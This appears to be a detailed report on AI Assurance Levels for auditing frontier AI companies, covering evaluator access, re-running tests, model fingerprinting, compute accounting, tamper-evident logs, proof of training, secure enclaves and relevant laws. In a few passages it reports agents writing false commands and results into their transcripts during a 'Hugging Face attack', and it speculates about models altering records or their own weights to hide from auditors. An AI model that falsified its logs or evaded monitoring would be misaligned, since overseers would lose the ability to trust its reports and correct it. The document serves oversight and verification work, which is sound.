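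With black-box access, an auditor can send a model inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box access also shows some of what happens inside the model, such as the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access adds the weights and everything else. The boundaries are a little blurred, because the paper's glossary counts chains of thought as gray-box information but the scale includes them at AAL-1.

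An AI Assurance Level measures how confident an auditor can be in the audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could work for years at AAL-3 and conclude, with high assurance, that a company's safeguards are very poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. For example, they suggest that the most advanced companies could include any that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time.

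### AAL-1: testing the model, trusting the history

An AAL-1 audit concerns one AI system. The auditor runs her own private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack code, and tries some ways to get around the safeguards. She can also test the model with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. She reads documents the company has chosen for her and asks key staff who is responsible for what.

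At the end she might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new types of cyberattack. That conclusion rests mainly on her own work. But she has only the company's attestations about how it trained the model. Brundage and colleagues say auditors at this level take representations "largely at face value".

The authors expect AAL-1 to reveal dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures of safeguards, and obvious contradictions between a company's policies and its documents. They expect it to miss abilities that take skill to bring out, differences between what the documents describe and what staff do, systems or training runs the company has not mentioned, and deliberate concealment.

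An AAL-1 auditor would probably have missed the gap in Anthropic's biological weapons filters. Testing them through the ordinary API could have shown that they worked well there, and she would have had no reason to look at the contractors' conversations they did not cover.

Even an auditor's own test results depend on the company's cooperation. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies have updated a model during testing, swapped in a weaker version when their servers were overloaded, or set very low limits on the number of queries. An auditor who unknowingly tests a weaker version will underestimate what the full version can do.

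The paper acknowledges that some other professions would not call AAL-1 work an audit. Financial auditing is one, since ISA 580 does not let auditors base a conclusion on representations alone. The paper includes AAL-1 because it still provides better evidence than a company's self-assessment.

### What an AAL-2 auditor checks for herself

At AAL-2 the auditor uses the company's documents to decide where to look, but bases her conclusions on evidence she gathers over several months. If the company has written a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, she verifies most or all of it. In the earlier example, a reviewer who was 95% sure of each of five independent facts could be only 77% sure that all five were true. If checking raised her confidence in each to 99%, she could be 95% sure of all five.

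**Re-running the company's tests.** The auditor repeats a sample of the company's internal evaluations to see whether staff ran them as described. This can reveal selective reporting as well as mistakes. Suppose a company ran each of its tests for dangerous abilities five times and reported only the lowest score. A fresh run would score higher than the reported result five times in six, compared with half the time if the company had reported an ordinary run. If the auditor repeats ten tests, the chance of getting a higher score on at least eight is about 78% if the company reported selectively and about 5% if it did not. Scores vary from run to run, so one higher score would prove nothing, but higher scores on most of the tests would be hard to attribute to chance.

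However, an auditor who faithfully repeats flawed experiments, such as Anthropic's SHADE-Arena experiments, will reproduce their flaws. She therefore also needs to attack the system in ways the company did not choose.

The auditor checks whether decisions followed policy by comparing the written rules with release checklists, minutes and escalation logs, which record problems that staff raised with their managers. Records made at the time are more useful for this than a policy document or a manager's summary. For example, an auditor who read only OpenAI's incident response policy would not learn that on-call staff saw no need to stop the test after June's security alert.

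**Interviewing staff across functions.** AAL-1 interviews mostly cover the company's structure and reporting lines. At AAL-2, the auditor asks people in safety, security, policy and engineering how they make decisions in practice. If the policy gives the safety team a veto over releases, she can ask an engineer what happened the last time the team objected. The answers help her decide which records to request. They are still statements from company staff, though, and people who fear being fired may not answer.

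Log samples can replace some of the company statements about training that METR had to accept in 2025. If a company states that no grader saw a model's chains of thought, the auditor can check this by reading a random sample of what the graders received, as Redwood suggested. The auditor must draw the sample herself, from a list of training runs that she has reason to think is complete.

She can do less about training runs missing from the list. AAL-2 gives her records of how the company allocated its computing power, which she can compare with the runs she knows about. But Brundage and colleagues say that compute accounting, which tracks how a company used its computing power, is technically hard, and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take claims about it on trust.

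An AAL-2 auditor also verifies that customers are using the model she examined. One way is to compare the statistical signatures, or fingerprints, of the examined and deployed models. She sends both the same prompts many times and compares how often each reply appears.

The audited model might answer "yes" to a prompt 50% of the time, while the deployed one does so 60% of the time. With 100 replies from each, the auditor couldn't conclude much, because two identical models would differ by at least ten percentage points about 18% of the time. With 1,000 replies from each, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. If she can read the probabilities directly from both systems, she needs far fewer queries.

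A project called stampr-AI already checks APIs for changes in such fingerprints. But Brundage and colleagues warn that the limits of fingerprinting are poorly understood, and that researchers have hardly studied whether it can detect changes outside the weights, such as new filters or different standing instructions to the model. If a company switched off a filter without changing the model, the fingerprint might still match.

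### The release review at both levels

Suppose an AAL-1 audit covers the claim "the release review was followed for this model". The company gives the auditor its release policy, the signed form and the panel's test results. The head of safety states in writing that the panel approved the model before launch. The auditor checks that the form names the right model and that the scores meet the panel's thresholds. Her own tests give broadly similar results.

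She can report that she found nothing to contradict the claim. But if the panel had signed the form a week after the launch and somebody had backdated it, she would have seen the same documents.

At AAL-2 she gets the server log that shows when customers began using the model, and compares it with when the document system recorded the signatures. She re-runs some of the panel's tests. She finds in the minutes that the panel approved the model on condition that engineers strengthen one of the filters, so she checks that the deployed version has the stronger filter. She also asks the engineer who launched the model what he was waiting for before launching it.

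If everything is consistent, she can report that she "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment", to use an example from Brundage and colleagues. The head of safety's letter then adds very little to her evidence.

She is still assuming that the logs are genuine and that the parts of the company she sampled resemble the rest. According to the paper, AAL-2 should catch negligence, basic security failures, cherry-picked test results and departures from policy in the areas the auditor examines, but not problems outside those areas, secret training runs, long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud. AAL-2 auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

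That assumption makes the paper's glossary too generous in matching AAL-2 with reasonable assurance in financial auditing, because financial auditors have to plan for fraud as well as error.

### A true finding about the wrong thing

An auditor can verify every fact about one system and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, meaning a wrong conclusion from treating a part, or a simplified picture, as enough to judge the whole.

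In the Hugging Face attack, for example, most of the agents ran on an internal research model. If an auditor had examined OpenAI's main public model that June and found its safeguards excellent, her finding could have been true. But a reader who concluded from it that OpenAI had its AI systems under control would have been wrong within weeks, because the danger came from a model she had not examined.

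The same mistake can occur when a company changes a filter or gives a model new tools after the audit. It can also occur when an auditor tests parts of a system separately, because a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when the full system lets it take many actions in a row. In security, a company may protect its products well but leave its training computers exposed, as described in the discussion of SOC 2 reports.

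AAL-1 auditors knowingly accept several of these risks. Readers can infer little about the company as a whole from their conclusions unless it does almost nothing besides run the audited system. An AAL-2 auditor examines company practices, often looks at more than one system, and does some continuous monitoring. She can therefore rule out more of these errors, though not the one in the example if she never learns that the internal model exists.

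### Where the existing assessments fall

Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. Ordinary public access falls short of AAL-1, so The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* overrates most outside testing when it says that current practice roughly matches Level 1.

The other placements in the table come from comparing each assessment with the published criteria, and the scale's authors might disagree with them.

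| Assessment | Placement | Whose judgement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report | AAL-1 | The scale's authors | They do not give reasons in detail |
| METR's evaluations of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | AAL-1 | Inferred from the criteria | A few weeks of testing, with OpenAI's statements about training taken on trust |
| METR's *Frontier Risk Report* | AAL-1, with some of the scope of AAL-2 | Inferred from the criteria | METR assessed whole companies but relied on them for much of the evidence |
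| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation | No clear level | Inferred from the criteria | They sampled records as an AAL-2 auditor would, but studied one incident for six days |
| Apollo's work at OpenAI | Access close to AAL-2 | Inferred from the criteria | Four months, with training data, records and staff discussions |
| METR's work at Anthropic from October 2026 | Access close to AAL-2 or beyond it | Inferred from the criteria | Access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams |
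| SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates | Outside the scale | Inferred from the criteria | They do not assess the main risks from the models |

The paper comments on the Codex-Max evaluation without giving it a level. It calls the evaluation a step towards assessing a whole organisation, because METR used private statements from OpenAI about its future plans to project what later models could do. These statements gave METR a wider view of the company but also increased its reliance on company representations.

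Of these cases, the two embedded arrangements are the closest to AAL-2 pilots. They began in the autumn, a little after the "early to mid-2026" that the paper had suggested. Whether they reach AAL-2 will depend on what the evaluators verify, since a team with a company laptop can still accept a manager's answer without checking it. Apollo's work also covers only four claims about models acting covertly, so even a thorough evaluation would provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's weights are protected from theft.

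More pilot audits may follow. Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, founded AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes audits of frontier AI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he says the institute plans pilot audits to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100", but does not intend to become the auditor itself.

AVERI has its own interest in the idea. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account and could benefit if audits become common. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies have also donated, though not executives.

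### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only query a model miss too much. An auditor who gets a model to do something dangerous has shown that it can. If she fails, the model may be safe, or she may not have found the right prompt. With access to the weights, she can mount stronger attacks, study the model's internal workings, or train it further to see whether a hidden ability emerges. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

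Brundage and colleagues largely agree. They cite the argument and say that greater assurance will probably require deeper access. But their scale does not guarantee white-box access until AAL-3, so neither level they recommend for the near term would fully satisfy Casper and colleagues.

How much white-box access would help depends on the claim. It would help most with a claim such as "this model cannot help someone build a biological weapon", because a failed attempt to bring out the ability is stronger evidence when the auditor could use every available method. It would help less with claims about training, such as "we never trained this model on the test questions" or "no grader saw its chains of thought". To check those, the auditor needs records and logs, and AAL-2 gives her samples of them. The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 therefore probably matters more than access to the weights for replacing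 representations about a company's past conduct.

### Secrecy, cost and the shortage of auditors

Deeper access puts more of a company's trade secrets at risk. Privacy law may also restrict who can see some of the data, and export controls may prevent foreign auditors from seeing certain technical information.

Besides on-site reviews, Brundage and colleagues propose monitored laptops, penalties for leaks, and dividing sensitive material among several auditors so that no one person sees it all. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests that at least one leading company considers some of these precautions workable.

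When specialists divide the material, they can miss contradictions between two documents because only someone who reads both will notice. The paper calls for a lead auditor to combine the findings, but this helps only if the specialists report the details that turn out to matter.

Auditors also need to keep their test questions private, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them. The paper therefore calls for secure test environments that hide the auditor's questions from the company and the company's secrets from the auditor. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using protected areas of Nvidia chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

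The authors argue that companies should pay for more assurance only where the risks justify it, and they expect automation to reduce some of the expense. Their cost figures may be too low for work that uses a lot of computing. METR used about $400,000 in free credits in the Hugging Face investigation, which is within their range for a whole AAL-1 audit. Still, a million dollars is a small sum for a company that trains frontier models. Its engineers' time and any delay to a release may matter more.

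Skilled people may be harder to find than money. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. They put Apollo's staff at about 15 to 20. If Apollo has not grown since, examining four claims at OpenAI takes 30% to 40% of its staff (six people) for four months.

The authors think existing talent could provide broad coverage at the lower levels, partly by training academics to participate. Brundage told Fortune that accounting, assurance and testing firms could move into the field, or that start-ups could form to do the work. Accenture, through its appointment at Anthropic, is an early example of a large firm moving into the field, and its joint business with Anthropic shows why independence will be difficult.

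AAL-2 calls for auditors to earn their income from a range of clients, and for a waiting period before staff move between an audited company and its auditor. Independence rules in other industries often treat a client as a concern once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. A firm that audited only frontier AI companies, all paying the same, would need seven clients to stay under 15% and eleven to stay under 10%. There may not be that many such companies, and the authors accept that the threshold might have to be higher. They would prefer other ways to fund audits, such as through insurers or an industry levy, but say there is little evidence yet on which would work best.

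### Could an AAL-1 label mislead people?

A company could pay for a three-week AAL-1 audit and announce that it had passed an independent safety audit. Many readers would not know that the auditor had taken the company's account of its training on trust. Some might think that "Level 1" was the top grade.

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its level, scope, exclusions and reservations, and they want conclusions to lapse or come under review when the system changes significantly. They also treat AAL-1 as a starting point and want the leading companies to move beyond it soon. Without any outside audit, the public would have only the company's own claims.

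Those answers make AAL-1 worth doing, but they don't remove the problem. The paper notes that the public has long believed financial audits guarantee more than they do. Under its proposal, an AI company could publish a summary of its audit, with the auditor attesting that the summary is fair. If the company leaves the assurance level out of its press release, few readers will look for it in the summary.

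A single level can also hide large differences within one audit. In its evaluation of GPT-5, METR measured the model's time horizon itself but relied on OpenAI's word that nobody had suppressed the model's abilities. Labeling the whole evaluation AAL-1 would understate the evidence for the time horizon without showing which claim rested on OpenAI's word. The framework allows different levels for different risks, and auditors could go further by marking each conclusion that depends on an unchecked company representation. METR's table of OpenAI's assertions about Codex-Max came close to this.

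## Audits designed to withstand deception: the two highest AI Assurance Levels

An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving her. This is especially risky for a claim such as "we have made no undisclosed training run above the threshold", where the threshold is a total number of calculations set by a law or an agreement. A company with a hidden run would make this claim as readily as an honest one, and tests of its declared models would not reveal the run.

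At AAL-3 the lead auditor works with the company for several years. She can examine any system or decision, and she follows training runs and releases as they happen. She should catch most concealment, but she still assumes that the monitoring works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. The paper that defines the scale accepts that a very sceptical reader would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

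At AAL-4, auditors plan for a rich and skilled company that cheats wherever it can, so they also check the chips, the logging software and one another's work. The paper that defines the scale borrowed this standard from arms control and, in January 2026, described it as infeasible with existing methods.

### Compute accounting

A large training run occupies many chips for weeks or months, so an auditor who knew what every chip was doing could not miss it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which the data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, the auditor verifies the register, and the company shows that the unexplained chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) are too few for a violation. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) applies this reasoning to negative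 claims: if the verified jobs add up to the data centres' total capacity, there was no room for another run.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A company has 100,000 chips, which provide 72 million chip-hours in a month of 720 hours. Its records explain 70 million of them. If each chip can do 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the missing 2 million chip-hours could have supplied

2,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 operations

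That is well below a threshold of 10^25. But engineers can spread a run over several months, and the same gap over four months would allow about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. Fewer than 2,800 chips running continuously would fill the gap.

| Share of chip-hours unexplained | Possible operations in one month | Months needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 × 10^25 | Just under 1 |
| 2.8% (the example) | 2.9 × 10^24 | 3.5 |
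| 1% | 1.0 × 10^24 | 9.6 |
| 0.5% | 5.2 × 10^23 | 19 |

*Illustration only.*

This company would have to account for more than 99% of its chip-hours to rule out a hidden run lasting a year. A gap of 2.8% could mean that chips were idle or broken, so it doesn't prove that the company cheated. The auditor could check this with sensors outside the chips, one of the methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025).

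She also has to assume how efficiently the hidden work ran. If it ran twice as efficiently as in the example, it would pass the threshold in two months. One option in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* is to assume that the chips ran at maximum efficiency, which is cautious but makes small gaps look more dangerous.

A company could also hide the run among the chip-hours that the records do explain, for example by labelling it as customer traffic. The auditor can catch this by re-running randomly chosen parts of the recorded work. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 2.5% of the 280 million that the company explains over four months. If she checks 50 random chip-hours, she will miss the false label about 28% of the time, but if she checks 150, she will miss it only about 2% of the time. The re-runs need a data centre that both sides trust with the company's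 code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

With compute accounting, the auditor no longer has to rely on the company's statement that no large run is missing from the records. But the auditor still has to assume that it knows about all the company's chips. A company might own a second site or rent chips from a cloud provider under another name. Scher and Thiergart would therefore track AI chips from the factory onwards, partly because separate data centres can train one model together. They give a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could take part, and the hidden run in the illustration needs only slightly more than half that many.

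### Tamper-evident logs

Compute accounting is no more reliable than the register it is based on, which the company keeps. A tamper-evident log makes it hard to rewrite old entries without the auditor noticing.

Each new entry in the log includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone changes a single character of the file. Altering an old entry therefore breaks every later link in the chain. The company must also send the auditor the latest hash at regular intervals, because otherwise it could rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards.

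With such a log, the auditor no longer has to rely on the company's statement that nobody has changed the records. The log would have exposed the backdated release form in the earlier example, because the signature would appear after the entry for the launch. But the auditor still has to trust that each entry was true when the system wrote it, and that the system recorded everything. For example, the log would have preserved the false commands and results that some agents put in their transcripts during the Hugging Face attack.

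### Proof of training

Suppose the register attributes 5 million chip-hours to training a model. A proof of training is evidence that the company did that work with the data and method it declared. The proof replaces statements such as "we trained this model only on these data" and lets the auditor count those hours as explained, but it cannot show that there was no other run.

The simplest approach is to replay parts of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides a run into segments, saves the model's state at the start of each one, and commits to the saved states and the results with hashes. After the trainer has committed, a random draw decides which segments the verifier will repeat. She starts from the saved state, uses the same data, and compares her final weights with the committed ones. They will not match exactly, because computers round numbers slightly differently.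 *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights, and allows for the differences that arise between types of hardware even when the trainer is honest.

Replay is much better at finding large lies than small ones. Suppose a training run has 100 segments and a verifier repeats ten at random. If the trainer faked 20 segments, the verifier will find at least one fake about 90% of the time. If the trainer tampered with only one, the verifier will find it 10% of the time, yet one segment might be enough to train the model on the questions from a safety test.

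In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) try to close this gap by recording every update to the model. Their software adds a compressed fingerprint of the weights (the parameters that training adjusts) and a hash of the training data to a signed log, and it replays a few randomly chosen updates. They designed the fingerprint so that a trainer who makes an undeclared change must either alter the fingerprint or change many weights, which makes the cheating easier to detect by replay. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. On the 2-billion-parameter model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

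Frontier models can have more than a trillion parameters, at least 500 times as many. The practical version of the method also relies on a scrambled program that runs on the trainer's own computers and signs the log. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, forge or modify this program without breaking the log. That may be reasonable for researchers competing on a public leaderboard, one of the uses they propose, but it is a much less safe assumption for a large AI company that controls the computers and employs skilled security engineers.

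Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. They are mathematical proofs that a computation gave a stated result, and they reveal nothing else about the private inputs. An auditor could check one without trusting the company's computers or seeing its weights. But the proofs take an enormous amount of computation to produce, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes training as substantially harder to prove than ordinary use of a model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for VGG-11, a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

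Liang and colleagues get much faster results by proving a finished model's test score instead. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor chooses some test questions, and the trainer proves the committed model's score on them. The main operations took 41 to 59 seconds to prove for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The auditor could check the proof in under half a second. These timings cover the main operations, measured separately, and leave out some parts of a complete proof.

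This would replace the company's statement that "our model scored this much on your test". It would not show how the company trained the model or whether it trained others. The auditor also has to send the company her questions, so she cannot safely reuse them on its next model.

### Hardware attestation

An auditor can also learn what a chip did by having the chip sign a report about its software. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes a certificate for the signing key that the chip derives from them. When the computer starts, it hashes each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of hashes. The auditor compares these hashes with the ones she expects. She also sends a fresh random number for the chip to include in the report, so the company cannot pass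 off an old report as new.

A hash identifies a program but does not show what it does. The auditor therefore needs the source code, and she must be able to build the program from it and check that the result has the same hash.

Hardware attestation replaces the company's statement that certain chips ran a certain program. If signed reports show that 60,000 chips ran only the software that serves customers, and that software cannot train a model, the auditor can exclude those chips from her search for a hidden training run. She still has to trust the manufacturer to protect its keys and to supply firmware that reports accurately. Firmware is the chip's built-in software, and it is usually secret. AAL-4 auditors would destroy some chips to look for signs of tampering.

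Most current AI chips were not designed to resist an owner with a state's resources. Scher and Thiergart discuss adding a secure processor beside each chip, inside a case that destroys the chip if somebody opens it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

They also propose a simpler precaution that doesn't require the auditor to see any code. Groups of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection could carry text to and from customers, but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. The auditor would then have to trust that nobody had added another cable, though an inspector could check for one.

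### Secure enclaves and double-blind tests

An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. An evaluator can put secret test questions into the enclave, and a company can put in a secret model, without either seeing the other's material. Both can use a report signed by the chip to check what software is running.

Evaluators often rely on a company's statements that it did not keep their questions and that they tested the right model. Enclaves make these statements unnecessary. Enclaves do not reveal undisclosed training runs, but an auditor can use them to test any model she finds.

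In 2024, OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the UK AI Security Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the partners used an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The test put no real secrets at risk, because GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for the institute's confidential questions. The researchers could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

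With everyone on a call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. The computers took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that to transfer the material, run the test and return the results, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on a test and run it in an enclave. It gave little evidence that either would trust the enclave with something valuable, and OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not achieve this central goal.

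*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to the model that customers use. The enclave publishes a signed record linking a model's hash to its test results. If the company also serves its customers from enclaves, a customer's computer can check that each reply comes from the model the auditor tested. This is much more direct evidence than the statistical fingerprints used at AAL-2.

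They built a prototype with a compressed version of Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter open model, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three tests. The enclave ran on ordinary processors instead of AI chips, so it was very slow:

| | Enclave on ordinary processors | Normal AI chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Score on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 58.9% |

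*The enclave ran a compressed model with less room for text, which accounts for much of the difference in scores.*

The lower score matters for an audit because the enclave test underestimated what the full model could do. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a version using AI chips with built-in enclaves would not need to compress a model of this size and would add much less cost.

Google tested such a version in 2026, this time with a proprietary model and private questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that evaluators had previously protected their questions with contracts and no-logging rules. In the pilot, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single H100 chip in Google's cloud. The questions came from a reserve set belonging to MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, and no model had ever processed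 them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content.

AVERI needed to know that Google's code would not send the questions out of the enclave, but Google wanted to keep parts of that code secret. Trask and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the hidden parts may use only approved operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send data anywhere. But rewriting Gemini's software to fit this rule was too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. Google told AVERI about the problem, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

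Google also owned the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report about what was running. An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud's owner, as long as the owner does not conspire with the chip maker. Here that owner was also the company under test, and some of its code was hidden. AVERI was therefore better protected than if it had sent its questions through an ordinary API, but it still relied on Google for more than "double-blind" suggests. Many of the people who wrote the technical report work for Google or OpenMined, and Brundage of AVERI is also an author.

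### Independent teams, surprise inspections and bounties

The remaining methods need no new technology. At AAL-4, several audit teams examine the company, each chosen independently and given full access. This replaces the lead auditor's assurance that she looked carefully and reported honestly. If three teams each have a 30% chance of missing a hidden run, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if all three start from the same incomplete list of data centres, extra teams will not help. The scale therefore calls for teams with no shared dependencies.

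Unannounced inspections replace a company's statement that "these are all the chips at this site". Inspectors can count the chips, compare them with the register and install cameras to show whether anyone removes any. Scher and Thiergart say physical inspections could start immediately if inspectors had access.

The timing of inspections has to be unpredictable. Suppose a company uses undeclared chips at a site for 120 days of the year. Inspectors who visit on four randomly chosen days will miss that period about 20% of the time, and with twelve visits they will miss it less than 1% of the time. If the company knew the dates, it could remove the chips beforehand. Inspectors also have to know that the site exists. They cannot tell by looking at a rack whether it is being used to train a secret model or to serve customers, so they also need the logs and the signed reports from the chips.

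A whistleblower bounty rewards people who disclose theft or unaccounted computing power. It replaces the company's statement that nobody there knows of a hidden run. If 30 people know about the run and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 79%. With only five people, that chance falls to 23%, but a bounty that doubled each person's chance of reporting would raise it to 41%.

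These figures are based on the assumption that people decide independently, but a whole team can stay silent out of fear, and the dismissals at OpenAI may have added to that fear. A reward also gives people a reason to exaggerate, so auditors should treat a report as a lead and look for records that confirm it. Bounties may become less effective as companies automate more of their research, because fewer people will know what any particular set of chips is being used for.

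### Which methods work at production scale

No new technical method has yet replaced a frontier company's statements about its training runs. Testing in enclaves comes closest, and it works for a model small enough to fit on one chip. Larger models need many chips working together, and Trask and colleagues name this as their next challenge.

| Method | Evidence so far | Use at a frontier company now |
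|---|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Worked-out proposals | An auditor can compare records with known runs, but proving that the records are complete is much harder |
| Tamper-evident logs | Mature cryptography, used in the training and enclave prototypes | Practical for selected records; AAL-4 would require them across the company |
| Proof of training by replay | Models with up to 2 billion parameters | Not yet |
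| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Small networks | No |
| Hardware attestation | Available on some chips and used in the Google pilot | Possible for some systems, but not yet a way to account for every chip |
| Enclaves for tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one chip | Practical for small models |
| Independent teams, inspections and bounties | No new technology needed | Yes, if the company agrees or a law requires it |

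*The last column is a judgement based on the published tests and proposals.*

An auditor who wanted to start today would therefore begin with people and ordinary records. She could count the chips, compare the count with sales records and cloud bills, and ask why each large gap exists. These checks would not satisfy a determined sceptic, but the company would have to prepare consistent false records in several places to deceive the auditor.

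### Cost, secrecy and new weak points

The extra computing could cost far more than the audit, which costs several million dollars a year. If a training run costs $100 million and a proof method makes it 19% longer, the company might pay another $19 million. Liu and Sharma measured that overhead on a far smaller model, so the overhead for a large run could be higher or lower. Replaying a random 1% of a run is more realistic because it would cost about 1% as much as the original run.

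Companies also have good reason to worry about secrecy, because a complete register of jobs would show a competitor which research ideas they were pursuing and how much they were spending on each. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs may eventually let auditors check such records without reading them. For now, auditors usually have to see the material, and the Google pilot shows how hard it is to convince someone that code is safe without letting them see it.

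Verification equipment can itself create security problems. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, including measuring side effects of a computation, such as how long it takes. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that readers can choose which one to trust. But each enclave would hold a copy of the model and the questions, and a flaw in any one could leak both. Auditors are targets too, as the theft of METR's API key showed. At AAL-4, some auditors would therefore try to break the verification system.

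The most basic objection to these methods is that an auditor who no longer relies on an AI company's word about its software may instead rely on Nvidia, Intel or AMD. Nvidia is not neutral, because it sells chips to the companies under audit and benefits when they train larger models.

Moving trust in this way can still make the evidence much stronger. A manager can make a false statement by signing a letter, but to fake a signed report from a chip, the company would have to break the chip's security or get help from the manufacturer, which would be risking its reputation with every other customer. Trask and colleagues add that the manufacturer's secret firmware is the same for all users, so the operator of one data centre cannot alter it to deceive one auditor. The improvement is smaller when the same company makes the model, runs the cloud and verifies the report.

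### Do domestic audits need treaty-grade proof?

Much of the research on these methods concerns agreements between rival countries. Scher and Thiergart ask how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. The party cheating might then be a government that can bar inspectors, threaten whistleblowers and order its chip makers to help.

A company is in a much weaker position against its own government. A regulator with the right legal powers could enter its buildings, question its staff under oath, and demand records from its chip suppliers and electricity company, and managers who lied could go to prison. Scher and Thiergart note that physical access can often replace advanced technology. In the compute example, a domestic auditor could visit the roughly 2,800 chips behind the gap, read their maintenance records and look at the code they were running. She would not need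 a zero-knowledge proof, because the law could let her see the company's secrets and punish her for leaking them.

On this view, AAL-3 with surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would be enough for most domestic purposes and far easier to introduce than AAL-4. This argument is strong where the main danger is a dishonest company.

According to the paper that proposed the scale, AAL-4 could nevertheless become necessary within a single country if AI systems become much more capable. One reason, suggested by the Hugging Face attack, is that a company's managers could be honest with an auditor and still give her records that the company's models had altered.

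Prison sentences and whistleblower rewards do not deter a model, but attested software and logs that agents cannot rewrite might limit what it can hide. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to change its own weights or test environment inside an enclave, the hashes would stop matching and the system would shut down. Nobody has shown that this would stop a highly capable model. Still, a domestic auditor may need such protection before any country needs it to enforce a treaty.

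## What laws and public commitments require auditors to verify

A domestic auditor would need much less technology to catch a dishonest company if the law gave her access to its records, but few laws do so yet. Illinois will require AI companies to hire an outside auditor from 2028, and is the only American state that will. California and New York make companies publish reports about their safety practices and penalise false ones. The European Union also lets its officials demand information and test models themselves. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in which they promised to use outside auditors.

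### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Must there be an outside audit? | What evidence must it rest on? | What access must the company give? | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | "Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" | All materials reasonably necessary | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
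| California SB 53 | No | No rule | None to an auditor | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, but they regulate who may do audits | Standards that the state has yet to set | None, because the audit is optional | SB 53's penalty, if the statement concerns catastrophic risk |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No rule | None to an auditor | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
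| EU AI Act | No, but the European Commission may evaluate a model | Company documents, then the Commission's own tests if those are insufficient | Information, access to the model and source code, if the Commission asks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
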